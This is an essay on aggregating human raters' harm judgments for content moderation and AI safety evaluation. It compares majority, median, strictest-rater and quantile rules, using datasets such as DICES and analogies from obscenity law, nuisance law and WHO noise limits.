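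In practice, Perspective API's score may not be a reliable estimate of how many people would object. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters, partly because Jigsaw normalized it on data that was half toxic and half not. Researchers who used the tool as a benchmark will need another, since Jigsaw is closing it on December 31, 2026.

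The share of raters who flag an item still carries some information about severity, because if raters differ only in threshold, a more severe item never gets fewer flags. But the share doesn't rise evenly with severity. On the five-rater panel, items at 6 and 8.9 both get 80%, and everything from 9 upwards gets 100%. When raters disagree about categories, the share no longer reliably ranks items by severity, because a mild insult that everyone recognizes can get more flags than a grave harm that only half of them recognize.

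Jigsaw ran a contest on ranking comments by severity, which closed in 2022, and acknowledged that people have their own bar for toxicity. It described majority voting as a workaround that loses information, and asked raters to compare pairs of comments instead. Das, Saha and Das (2022), in *Which one is more toxic?*, entered models trained on older datasets. One trained on Civil Comments ordered 77.7% of the test pairs as the raters had, compared with 81.4% for the winning entry and 50% for guessing. On a separate set of about 30,000 pairs, it matched the raters on only 60%, though none of their single models exceeded 65% there. The share of raters who call a comment toxic therefore seems to be a usable but rough guide to its severity. These results slightly overstate how well the share works, because Das and colleagues gave the "severe toxicity" label three times the weight of ordinary toxicity.

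### The cyberbullying severity study

Bisharat and colleagues' study of Instagram comments shows how much a single label can leave out. Five workers graded each comment using the same rubric, which gave an example of each grade. A comment counted as cyberbullying if at least three of them graded it mild or higher. This is a majority rule applied at the boundary between "not cyberbullying" and "mild".

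Agreement was low even so. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32 across all 106,618 comments. Among the 9,553 cyberbullying comments with a single leading grade, it was 0.19 for the three grades of severity and 0.09 when "not cyberbullying" counted as a fourth. Some of the drop is to be expected, because the smaller set leaves out the many harmless comments on which workers agreed easily. The five labels on these 9,553 comments split as follows:

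| Split among the five workers | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| All five chose the same grade | 4.1% |
| Four to one | 21.6% |
| Three to two | 28.6% |
| Three to one to one | 25.3% |
| No grade had more than two votes | 20.4% |

A fifth of these comments therefore got their "majority label" from only two workers. Another 1,757 comments, or 15.5% of the cyberbullying, had no leading grade, so Bisharat and colleagues left them out of their main comparisons.

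The median grade would have avoided these ties. If two workers choose mild, two choose moderate and one chooses severe, mild and moderate tie, but the median is moderate. The most common grade can also be one that most raters did not choose. Of the 487 comments classed as severe, 59 had only two votes for severe. The other three workers chose lower grades, so the median would have been lower. A platform that wants the majority's view on a graded scale should therefore use the median.

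Many of the disagreements look like differences in threshold. Of the pairs of labels that differed, 68.7% were one grade apart, though many random pairs would be too on such a short scale. When the leading grade was mild, 96% of dissenting votes were for moderate. But when it was severe, 27% of dissenting votes were for mild. Some of the workers who chose mild may have read a threat as a joke or not been paying attention.

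Bisharat and colleagues also tested whether a model trained only on majority labels could predict how the workers had split. They measured its error with the Brier score, which adds the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a model is certain that a comment is moderate, and the workers split 60–40 between moderate and severe, the score is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. The model scored 0.294. Even a perfect model would average about 0.069, because five labels are a small sample of opinion.

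| Model | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Same model, with its confidence rescaled by one number | 0.182 | 50% |
| Same model, with a 12-number adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Same model, with a 12-number adjustment fitted to the workers' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on the workers' splits, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

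This is fairly favorable to majority labels, because much of the model's error was overconfidence, which Bisharat and colleagues could correct without retraining the model. The 12-number adjustment was less useful on datasets about irony and abuse of chatbots, where it did no better than rescaling by one number.

The correction works across the whole dataset, though, and is little help with individual comments. Bisharat and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to pick out the comments that had divided the workers, and this method scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A platform can use such a model to estimate how often its raters are likely to split, but for the most part not to predict which comments they will split over.

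### How the early evidence has aged

The Wikipedia study had already provided some evidence against majority labels. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some models on the majority's answer and others on the share of raters who saw an attack. Their best model scored 96.6 when trained on shares and 95.9 when trained on majority labels, even though the test was to predict the majority. Shares give a model more information because they distinguish a comment that six out of ten raters objected to from one that all ten objected to, while the majority label is the same for both.

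At Twitter, majority labels worked about as well as more elaborate ways of combining ratings. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022), in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, used about 380,000 tweets, with a median of five raters each, to train models to detect "marginally abusive" content. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.685 on a measure that balances missed abuse against false alarms. The best of five methods that weighted raters by their estimated accuracy scored 0.686, a difference well within chance. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that errors in estimating each rater's accuracy may have cancelled out the benefit of weighting.

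However, the labels in their test set were also majority votes, so a method that captured minority views better could not have scored higher for doing so. Bisharat and colleagues' results show how much such a test can miss. Two of their models scored almost the same at predicting the leading grade (0.685 and 0.696), but their Brier scores were 0.294 and 0.155, so one was far better at predicting how the workers had split.

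Since 2022, more researchers have treated disagreement as information worth predicting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) warns that looking for a single true label can bias results on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Majority voting remains common, however, and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* uses it for both human raters and AI models. The Twitter result is still a good reason to use majority voting when the aim is to predict what most raters would say, but it offers no evidence on whether a platform should have that aim.

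### Two sets of scores with the same average

Suppose five raters all score one post 5, and score another 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9. Both posts have a mean and median of 5, so the mean-score and majority rules treat them identically at any cutoff. The share of raters who flag each post differs, but which post has the larger share depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, all five raters flag the first post and three flag the second. With a cutoff of 6, nobody flags the first and two flag the second.

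These two posts are a strong objection to averaging when raters disagree about category, but a much weaker one when they differ only in threshold. Treating the posts alike seems wrong because two people think the second is close to the worst thing they could see. But if the same five people scored both posts, they disagree about which post is worse, which is not a threshold disagreement. The raters who gave the second post a 9 think it is worse than the first, and those who gave it a 1 think it is better. Raters who order items the same way can't produce this pattern. If every rater scores one post at least as high as another, the two means can be equal only if every rater gave both posts the same score.

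If different people scored each post, the posts could be equally severe, and the second panel might have happened to include two very lenient raters and two very strict ones. In that case the average is a reasonable estimate of severity, but an imprecise one. The standard error of the second mean is about 1.8 points, so another five raters from the same pool could easily produce a mean of 3 or 7. The two situations are hard to distinguish in datasets that assign different raters to each comment, as the Wikipedia one does.

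### Is a majority label a fact?

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, criticises majority voting for making subjective choices look like facts and silencing minorities. Muhumuza and colleagues, whose HateXplain models were too confident about disputed posts, make a similar complaint about averaging. When a dataset lists a comment only as "toxic", its users cannot see, for example, that two of five raters disagreed.

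The review adds that pursuing high agreement scores encourages researchers to drop unusual raters and labels. Wulczyn and colleagues did something milder in the Wikipedia study when they tried several wordings of their question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That is sensible if the other wordings were confusing. But a wording can also produce agreement by steering raters towards the same threshold, and the vote will then overstate how much they agree.

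The best reply is that a platform still has to decide whether a comment stays up or comes down, and any other rule would also impose a contested line on people who reject it. Majority rule at least imposes it on the fewest raters. A platform can also follow the majority without claiming that the majority is right, just as an election settles who governs without proving that the losing voters were mistaken. It could say that three of its five raters found the comment harmful.

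This reply justifies deciding by majority, but not throwing the other votes away. A platform can remove a comment on a three-to-two vote and still record how each rater voted. It could later apply a different rule without paying anyone to judge the comments again.

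## The case for following the strictest rater

Under the strictest-rater rule, a platform removes a comment if even one rater flags it, so no comment that a rater considers harmful stays up. No other *k*-of-*n* rule guarantees this. A platform using majority rule can record the votes of the raters it overrules, but the record doesn't help anyone the comment hurts.

### Why one flag might be enough

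The rule is most attractive when a harm can't be undone. A platform can restore a comment it removed by mistake, but it can't reverse a suicide that a comment encouraged. Decision theorists have a principle for such cases called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose missing a real harm is a loss of 100 and removing a harmless comment is a loss of 1. Keeping a doubtful comment risks a loss of 100, while removing it risks a loss of only 1, so under maximin the platform removes it.

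Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is. Taken literally, it would remove even comments that nobody flagged, since the whole panel could have missed something. The strictest-rater rule avoids this by treating a harm as possible only if somebody reports it. A more moderate argument weights the harm from each mistake by its probability. If, as before, leaving up a harmful comment is 100 times as bad as removing a harmless one, removal is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 101, or about 1%, and a single flag may be enough to raise it above that. This argument assumes that wrongful removals do little harm, but removing a plea for help or a warning about an abuser could do irreversible harm.

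Another argument is that most people may not notice the harm. Suppose only one rater in five recognizes a coded insult. On a random panel of five, at least one person will flag it 67% of the time, but a majority will only 6% of the time. Averaging scores is little better, because four scores of 1 and one of 9 have a mean of 2.6. The list of outdoor dangers in DisaBench, which fed a reader's agoraphobia, could easily look helpful to everyone on a panel except the person with agoraphobia.

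Equal votes are also easiest to defend when everyone has a similar amount at stake. If a comment attacks a small group, raters outside the group lose nothing by calling it harmless, and under majority rule they can outvote the people it attacks. Maximin can apply here too, if we compare people instead of outcomes and choose the policy under which the worst-off person does best. This rule favours removal if the comment hurts its target more than removal hurts its author.

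These last two arguments support following the rater who is exposed to the harm or understands it, but the rule follows whoever has the lowest threshold, who may be someone else. On the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, suppose the exposed rater is the one at 4. The rule removes an item with a severity of 3 because of the rater at 2, although the exposed rater would have left it up. Whether strict raters tend to be better informed is an empirical question.

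### Any criterion or any rater?

Some safety reviews of AI models already use a single-flag rule, but they apply it to criteria or passages rather than to raters. In *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark covering finance, medicine and law, raters mark a response unsafe if it meets any one of several criteria, even if it also contains elements of a refusal. The guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) tell raters to mark a whole response unsafe if any part of it is, but raters must find something actually unsafe, not just have doubts.

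Using the most severe score across criteria makes sense because harms of different kinds don't cancel out. Instructions for laundering money aren't made safer by containing no racial slurs. But when one rater calls a response unsafe and four call it safe, all five are answering the same question, so the four answers are evidence about whether the fifth is a mistake. The rule may therefore not suit disagreements between raters.

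The choice of rule also matters less when raters share a threshold. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained raters labelled 3,000 responses from AI models, and the majority decided each label. All three agreed on 2,750 responses, so switching to the strictest rater could have changed at most 250 labels, or about 8%. The researchers had settled much of the threshold before the vote by asking raters to apply written guidelines instead of their own beliefs, and by revising those guidelines over several rounds to resolve disagreements about edge cases.

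### How the size of the panel moves the line

Adding raters makes a majority vote more stable but makes the strictest-rater rule stricter. If each rater independently flags 2% of harmless items, the chance that none of *n* raters flags a given harmless item is 0.98ⁿ, which shrinks as the panel grows.

The lowest threshold also falls as the panel grows, even if nobody makes mistakes. If raters' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the lowest of *n* thresholds is 10/(*n* + 1) on average, while the median stays around 5.

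| Raters | Harmless items with at least one mistaken flag | Average lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 104 | 88% | 0.1 |

The rule "remove it if anyone objects" has no fixed meaning until the platform sets the size of the panel. A company that hired more raters to be more careful would remove more comments, even if the comments and each rater's standards stayed the same.

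An error rate of 2% is plausible. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the authors checked 76 responses that an automated judge had labelled safe. One author flagged one response, another flagged none and the third flagged three, which is 1.8% of their judgments. If they all read the same 76, a single-flag rule would mark three or four responses unsafe, or 4% to 5%. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the true rate of mistakes could be lower. Mistakes also tend to cluster on the same confusing items. When they do, fewer harmless items get a flag than the table suggests.

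The weight a lone flag deserves also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose again that one rater in five notices a certain harm, and that raters mistakenly flag 2% of harmless comments. On a panel of five, a harmful comment is more than four times as likely as a harmless one to get exactly one flag. If one comment in 200 contains such a harm, a lone flag raises the chance that a comment is harmful from 0.5% to about 2%, which is enough to justify removal under the earlier assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake is. On a panel of 104, a harm of this kind should draw about 21 flags, so a lone flag is almost certainly a mistake unless hardly anyone can see the harm.

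A platform can limit the problem by keeping its panels small and equal in size. When only one rater flags an item, it can also show that rater the item again before acting. If a rater's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, a 2% chance of a mistaken flag falls to 0.04%, and even a panel of 104 would wrongly flag only about 4% of harmless items. The second showing catches slips of attention but not low thresholds, because a rater who objects to mild swearing will object again.

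### The DICES conversations

Panels of 104 raters are unusual, but Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used one in *DICES Dataset* to rate the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had every rater judge every conversation. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Under the strictest-rater rule, a single rater who called everything unsafe would have decided all 350 cases, but that rater would have had little effect on a majority vote.

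The remaining 104 raters supplied 36,400 overall ratings. For each conversation, a rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. Aroyo and colleagues counted the overall rating as unsafe if any answer was "Yes", and as unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure". By this standard, 33% of the ratings were unsafe, 6% unsure and just over 60% safe.

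This is an "any yes" rule within one rater, and it has its own version of the panel-size problem. A rater who mistakenly answered "Yes" to 2% of the questions, independently each time, would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. The 33% also doesn't show how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the sample so that about half the conversations already had an unsafe label.

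Applying the same rule across raters would be far harsher. In-house experts rated more than 40% of the conversations, or at least 140, as benign. If the 104 raters each flagged 2% of these by mistake, the strictest-rater rule would mark about 123 of the 140 unsafe. Researchers who reuse the data don't have to pool it this way. *GRASP* (2023), for example, also applies an "any unsafe" rule to each rater's answers, but then uses the results to study how groups of raters differ.

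DICES also offers some evidence for listening to stricter raters. A trust and safety expert labelled each conversation for safety, and a pool of five experts verified the labels. The expert label differed from the majority view of a large and varied crowd on 34% of the conversations. In 30% (about 105 conversations), the expert label was "unsafe" but the majority's was not, and in 4% (about 14) the reverse was true.

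The crowd may still be right, because the experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, and the questions covered matters such as promoting brands and celebrities, which a company may forbid even if most people don't find it harmful. A difference in threshold also can't explain the whole gap, unless the 14 cases in the other direction are all mistakes.

Who is on the panel can matter as much as the rule. Of the 104 raters, 23 were Black. If only they recognized a certain racial insult, at most 22% of the pool would flag it, and the majority would call the conversation safe. With all 104 raters, a single-flag rule would catch the insult. But platforms usually have much smaller panels, and 28% of five-person panels drawn at random from this pool would have no Black members, so even the strictest rater on them would miss the insult.

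### The most susceptible reader

English judges once applied something like the strictest-rater rule to books. In *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked*, Mullin (2018) describes the 1868 case *Regina v. Hicklin*, which concerned an anti-Catholic pamphlet full of sexually explicit extracts from manuals for priests. Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn asked whether a publication tended to corrupt "those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might get hold of it. A book could be obscene because of its effect on the readers it was most likely to corrupt, even if it affected no one else.

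Mullin argues that Cockburn wanted a practical way to deal with the pamphlet, which had caused three years of public disorder, rather than a considered theory of obscenity. His test still remained in force in Britain and Canada until 1959, in the United States from 1896 to 1957, and in India until 2014. *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod's Criminal Law* (Ormerod and Laird, 2018) describes England's later statutory test as one that "substantially reproduces" Cockburn's.

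The U.S. Supreme Court ended the American version of the Hicklin test in *Roth v. United States* (1957). As the justices described it, the test let a court condemn a book for the effect of an isolated passage on particularly susceptible people. It was a single-flag rule in two ways, because one passage and one kind of reader were enough. The Court rejected the test because it could reach material that dealt with sex legitimately. It asked instead whether the dominant theme of the work as a whole would appeal to the average person's "prurient interest" in sex, judged by the standards of the community. A standard based on the average person is not always lenient, and the Court upheld Roth's conviction under it.

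The change in how courts treated passages is less relevant to AI safety than the change in how they treated readers. A paragraph of working instructions for a weapon is dangerous whatever surrounds it, whereas one explicit page may matter little in a long novel. One can therefore consistently keep the MLCommons rule about unsafe parts and reject a rule that follows the strictest rater.

The move to an average did not settle whose reactions to include. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), a mail-order seller of sexual material appealed because the trial judge had told the jury to consider the whole community, including children and sensitive people. The Court threw out the conviction because including children could lead a jury to "a much lower 'average'". It allowed the jury to count sensitive adults, since they belong to the community, but said it would be an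 error to focus on them.

If the most sensitive adult on the five-rater panel has a threshold of 2, the mean of all five thresholds is 5.2. Leaving that person out raises the mean to 6, and focusing on them lowers the line to 2. *Pinkus* permits counting the most sensitive adult along with the others but forbids focusing on that person. It also shows that a platform using an average still has to decide who belongs on the panel.

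Obscenity law is an imperfect guide for platforms. Cockburn's susceptible reader was imaginary, so a judge could imagine that reader to be as fragile as he liked, whereas a strict rater is a real person who has read the comment and objects to it. A legal system also has more reason than a platform to worry about false alarms. Pinkus had been sentenced to four years in prison, while the author of a removed comment usually loses only the comment.

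### Offence and unusual sensitivity

Philosophers have also objected more generally to giving the strictest person a veto. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and he complained that many people treat any conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves. A rule that acts on every flag cannot exclude such people.

Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, went further than Mill in supporting bans on some conduct that is merely offensive. But he wanted the law to cover only what is "apt to offend almost everybody", because people take real offense at advertisements, idle chatter and much else that is harmless. This is close to requiring all *n* raters to flag an item, which is the opposite of the strictest-rater rule.

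Feinberg later developed a more flexible test in his book *Offense to Others*. According to Stanley Brubaker's review, the test weighs how serious the offense is against how reasonable the conduct is. An offense is less serious if people can easily avoid it or chose to expose themselves to it, and conduct is more reasonable if it has social value or could not be done in a less offensive way. On this view, a single rater's objection to a post that users must click to open should count for less than the same objection to a post at the top of everyone's feed.

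Brubaker also quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart on using the law to protect people from distress at merely knowing that others are doing something they think wrong. This would leave only the "liberty to do those things to which no one seriously objects", which Hart considered worthless. The strictest-rater rule would leave users with about that much freedom if the panel were large enough.

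Simpson (2018) suggests in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that restricting offensive conduct can make people quicker to take offense. This is a conjecture, but the strictest-rater rule would be unusually vulnerable to such a feedback effect. If the rater with a threshold of 2 became more sensitive and moved to 1, the panel's line would also move to 1, while the median would stay at 5.

These arguments are about offense, and they are weaker against a rater who reports an injury. Private nuisance law, on which Feinberg modelled his test, has covered such cases. In *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888), a Massachusetts man complained that a church bell gave him convulsions. According to *Special Sensitivity and Nuisance* (Neyers, 2004), the court ruled against him because he alone was so badly affected and the bell-ringer had not acted out of malice. Neyers then asks what should happen if most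 of the town had the same disorder. The bell would harm the man no more than before, but his sensitivity would no longer be unusual. Under an ordinary-person standard, two people with identical injuries can therefore get different answers, depending on how sensitive their neighbours are.

English courts have not settled the problem. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Falcons* (2026) describes a dispute between falcon breeders in Cornwall and a neighbour whose building work, scaffolding business and badly parked excavator disturbed the birds in the breeding season. Three falcons died, and the breeders lost £258,500 in all. Two of the three appeal judges found no nuisance, because nuisance law protects only ordinary uses of land and breeding falcons is not one. A different majority found the neighbour negligent, because he knew the birds were sensitive and could have parked the excavator elsewhere.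 The court has given permission for an appeal to the Supreme Court, so the result may change.

The negligence ruling suggests a middle position, in which the general threshold is based on the ordinary person, but someone who knows about a particular vulnerability has to take reasonable care over it. A platform would then have to take account of any sensitivity a rater had told it about, but wouldn't have to guess at others.

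Narayan (1990), in *Offensive Conduct*, criticizes the law's "standard person" for leaving out interests that only some groups have. She argues that the law should routinely consider protecting these interests, whether they come from natural vulnerabilities or from ones that society has created. She would extend protection to special cultural sensibilities only when there are special reasons. She also rejects measuring the seriousness of an offense by how many people feel it, and asks whether they have good reasons to feel it.

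A platform could apply the same test to a flag from a single rater by asking the rater what the item does and to whom. If a rater with photosensitive epilepsy says that a flashing video could cause a seizure, the platform can check the claim by measuring the flashes. The result is the same even if the other 103 raters watched the video and felt nothing.

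## The case for a chosen quantile

A platform can draw a line between the strictest rater's threshold and the median by choosing what share of raters must find an item harmful before it removes the item. That share fixes a quantile of the raters' thresholds. The median is one such quantile, and the thresholds of the strictest and most lenient raters are the extremes. A quantile such as 25% is attractive because it gives sensitive raters more weight than majority rule does, without letting any one of them decide alone.

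On the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the 25% quantile is 4, the second-lowest threshold. The two strictest raters can get an item removed even if the other three would keep it. The strictest rater can't do this alone. If that rater began flagging everything, sincerely or not, the line would stay at 4.

Under this rule, the line also stays in about the same place as the panel grows. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the 25% line averages 2.5 with three raters, 3.3 with five and 2.5 with 104. It is higher with five because a quarter of five isn't a whole number and is rounded up to two raters. Under the strictest-rater rule, the average line falls from 2.5 with three raters to 0.1 with 104. Mistaken flags also have less effect. If each rater wrongly flags 2% of harmless items, at least two raters out of five will flag the same harmless item only 0.4% of the time.

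But the percentage determines how small a minority can get something removed. If only the Black raters in the DICES study, 22% of the panel, recognized a racial insult, a 25% rule would leave it up and a 20% rule would remove it.

### Deriving the percentage from costs

A platform can derive the percentage from how bad it considers each kind of mistake. Suppose that leaving an item up costs *a* for every rater who finds it harmful, and removing it costs *b* for every rater who accepts it. If a share *q* of the raters flag the item, the average cost per rater is *aq* for leaving it up and *b*(1 − *q*) for removing it. Removal is cheaper when

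*aq* > *b*(1 − *q*), which is the same as *q* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, an item comes down if more than 25% of raters flag it. On a panel of five, the loss for an item with one flag is 3 if it stays up and 4 if it comes down, so it stays up. With two flags, the loss is 6 if it stays up and 3 if it comes down, so it comes down. This puts the line at the panel's second-lowest threshold, which is 4. An item with a severity of 4.5 would come down, although a majority of the panel would keep it.

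The formula gives majority rule when the two costs are equal. When *a* is 3, each flag in effect counts as three votes, and someone who thinks raters should have equal votes may reject that. The usual defence is that the two sides have different amounts at stake.

The formula resembles the earlier argument for acting on a 1% chance of harm, but in that argument a flag was evidence about whether a comment was harmful at all. Here no rater is mistaken, so the share of raters who flag a comment measures how many people it harms by their own standards. This holds only if the raters resemble the people who will see the comment.

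### The pinball loss

The same answer comes from choosing the line itself. If the line *L* is above a rater's threshold *t*, some items that the rater finds harmful stay up. If it is below, some items that the rater accepts come down. When items are spread evenly along the scale, the number of such items is proportional to the distance between *L* and *t*, so the cost to that rater is

- *a*(*L* − *t*) if the line is above the threshold, and
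- *b*(*t* − *L*) if the line is below it.

Statisticians call this the pinball loss, or asymmetric absolute loss. Its graph is a V with one arm steeper than the other. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the costs for the five-rater panel are:

| Line | Cost of items left up | Cost of items removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 6 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 57 | 0 | 57 |

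Raising the line from 4 to 5 increases the loss by 3 for each of the two strictest raters and reduces it by 1 for each of the other three, so the total rises by 3. Lowering it from 4 to 3 reduces the loss by 3 for the strictest rater and increases it by 1 for each of the other four, so the total rises by 1. In general, the line with the lowest total loss has a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the thresholds below it. If items are bunched together instead of evenly spread, the totals change but the 25% quantile is still the best line, because the rule already makes the decision with the lower loss on every item.

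The pinball loss is useful in machine learning because a model trained to minimize it predicts a quantile instead of an average. But a platform that trains on harm scores has to reverse the percentage. Raters with low thresholds give high scores, so the 25% quantile of thresholds corresponds to the 75% quantile of scores.

### Estimating a low quantile from a few raters

A panel is a sample of the people whose thresholds matter. Suppose 15% of users would flag one comment and 35% would flag another. A 25% rule should keep the first and remove the second, but a random panel of five would remove the first 16% of the time and keep the second 43% of the time. With 50 raters, and 13 flags needed to remove a comment, those error rates fall to 3% and 7%.

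Lower quantiles are harder to estimate because few people have thresholds that low. If thresholds follow a bell curve and the panel is large, estimating the 25% quantile as precisely as the median takes about 18% more raters. The 10% quantile takes nearly twice as many raters as the median, and the 1% quantile takes almost nine times as many as the median.

In a small panel, a low quantile is just the strictest rater's threshold. This is true of the 10% quantile with ten or fewer raters, and of the 25% quantile with three. A platform can avoid this by estimating every rater's threshold from many items and taking the quantile across its whole workforce.

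### The WHO noise guidelines

Public health agencies have used a similar rule for noise. The same road can highly annoy one resident and hardly bother another, but everyone can agree on how loud it is. The World Health Organization's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) set limits according to the share of people who say noise highly annoys them. If each resident has a noise level at which they become highly annoyed, the level at which 10% are highly annoyed is the 10% quantile of those thresholds.

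WHO chose 10%. Surveys put that point at 53.3 decibels for road traffic, 53.7 for railways and 45.4 for aircraft, averaged over 24 hours with penalties for evening and night noise. WHO's equations for the link between noise and annoyance also show where other percentages would have put the limits:

| Share highly annoyed | Road | Rail | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no such level | 48 dB | 42 dB |
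| 10% | 53 dB | 54 dB | 45 dB |
| 20% | 64 dB | 62 dB | 51 dB |

Doubling the share from 10% to 20% would have raised the road limit by 11 decibels, a more than tenfold increase in sound energy. No road limit corresponds to a 5% share, because the fitted curve never falls below about 8%, even at the quietest levels surveyed.

The percentages came from expert judgment. The guideline group first considered 10% for high annoyance and 5% for highly disturbed sleep. It then decided that too many people would still be affected and lowered the sleep figure to 3%, partly to match WHO's 2009 guidelines on night noise. It kept 10% for annoyance because it is the less serious effect. On a scale from 0 (no disability) to 1, WHO gives high annoyance a weight of 0.02 and highly disturbed sleep a weight of 0.07. The group accepted no added risk of permanent hearing loss.

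The formula also gives a lower percentage for a worse harm. A 10% limit implies that highly annoying one person is 9 times as bad as restricting noise that one person would have tolerated. The 3% limit for disturbed sleep implies a ratio of about 32, which is 3.6 times as high. The weight for disturbed sleep is 3.5 times the weight for annoyance, but the group didn't set the figures this way, so the close match is probably luck.

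The guidelines also show how hard it is to estimate low quantiles. The night limit for aircraft is 40 decibels, a level at which 11% of people report highly disturbed sleep, nearly four times the 3% target. The group did not set a lower limit because it had no reliable data for lower noise levels. For annoyance, it had surveys of 34,112 people about road traffic and 17,094 about aircraft, far more people than on any panel of content raters.

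A quantile also leaves some people unprotected by design. The 2009 guidelines aimed to protect the whole population, including, to some extent, vulnerable groups such as children and the chronically ill. WHO says the 2018 limits may not fully protect all vulnerable groups.

### Low quantiles in preference learning

AI developers face the same choice when they train chatbots on people's preferences. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this method ranks responses by how often, on average, raters prefer them to the alternatives. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and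 would slightly prefer not to hear about a grant for poorer students, so it learns to mention the grant less often, which greatly harms the few who need it.

Their alternative was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so that a developer can judge the response by a low quantile of that range. They tested the idea on data in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and they didn't tell the model which was which. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of the prompts. Their best model did so for 32.1% when they used its average score, but for only 13.4% when they used the 1% quantile. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2% either way, slightly below the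 ordinary model's 68.2%.

These results support low quantiles as a safeguard, but they are weak evidence about thresholds. The disagreement in the data was between two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, which is closer to a disagreement about categories. The method also learns from comparisons, which can't reveal differences in threshold. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) later applied quantile regression, the standard use of the pinball loss, to reward models.

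More recent work often avoids the average without using a quantile. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among a chatbot's candidate responses by a formula that gives extra weight to dissatisfied raters. If *R* is a rater's satisfaction and E is the average over raters, a response's value is

*V* = −(1/*β*) log E[exp(−*βR*)].

*V* is close to the mean score when *β* is close to zero, and approaches the lowest score as *β* grows. In the earlier example, two sets of scores both have a mean of 5. If every rater gives a 5, *V* is 5 whatever *β* is. If the raters give 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9, *V* is 4.4 when *β* is 0.1 and 1.9 when *β* is 1.

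Zou and colleagues compared this rule with picking the response that had the highest average score, using separate groups of raters to choose the responses and to evaluate them. The rule raised the average rating from 7.56 to 7.84 overall, and from 7.62 to 8.18 on the fifth of prompts that caused the most disagreement. One likely reason the cautious rule did better even on average rating is that an average from a few raters is least reliable when they disagree, so a divisive response can get the highest average by luck.

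Getting several people to rate every response is expensive, so the method usually estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's score changes when the response is reworded. This estimate identified 64 of the 100 most disputed prompts, compared with about 20 by chance. Zou and colleagues recommend it for screening, not for measuring how much people disagree, and it doesn't show where any rater's threshold is.

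They also report a score that subtracts twice the spread of the ratings from their mean. This score can fall when a rater becomes more satisfied. If five raters all give a response a 5, its score is 5, but if one of them gives it a 9 instead, its score drops to 2.2. A quantile never falls when a rater becomes more satisfied, and neither does *V*.

### Why a tail mean is not a quantile

Some methods use the average of the worst cases, or tail mean, instead of a quantile. Economists call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. On the five-rater panel, the 40% quantile is 4, while the mean of the strictest 40% of thresholds (2 and 4) is 3. If the strictest rater's threshold fell from 2 to 0, the quantile would stay at 4, but the tail mean would fall to 2.

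The tail mean therefore takes account of how sensitive the most sensitive people are. This is an advantage if a low threshold reflects a severe injury, but it also gives more influence to a rater who exaggerates. Like any mean, the tail mean also depends on how the severity scale is numbered.

It also matters whether the tail consists of prompts, raters or something else. Zou and colleagues report that their rule raised the CVaR from 6.73 to 7.36, but they averaged over the worst 10% of prompts, which doesn't show that the least satisfied 10% of raters did better. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue that averages hide harm in the tail. Their framework can use CVaR in place of the average and apply it to differences among raters. But their main analysis applies it to the competing responses that a model might face, so it doesn't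 test how to combine thresholds.

### What a 25% rule does to disagreements about categories

A low quantile is much harder to defend when raters disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose 30% of raters object to blasphemy, a different 30% to swearing, and another 30% to jokes about the president. Majority rule would keep all three, since 70% of raters accept each one, but a 25% rule would remove them all.

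When raters differ only in threshold, the same strict people always do the flagging, and the rule removes only what the strictest quarter or so agree is harmful. But if raters disagree about which categories are harmful, each minority can remove whatever it dislikes, so the restrictions add up. A platform therefore has reason to check how its raters disagree before choosing a low quantile.

### Is the percentage arbitrary?

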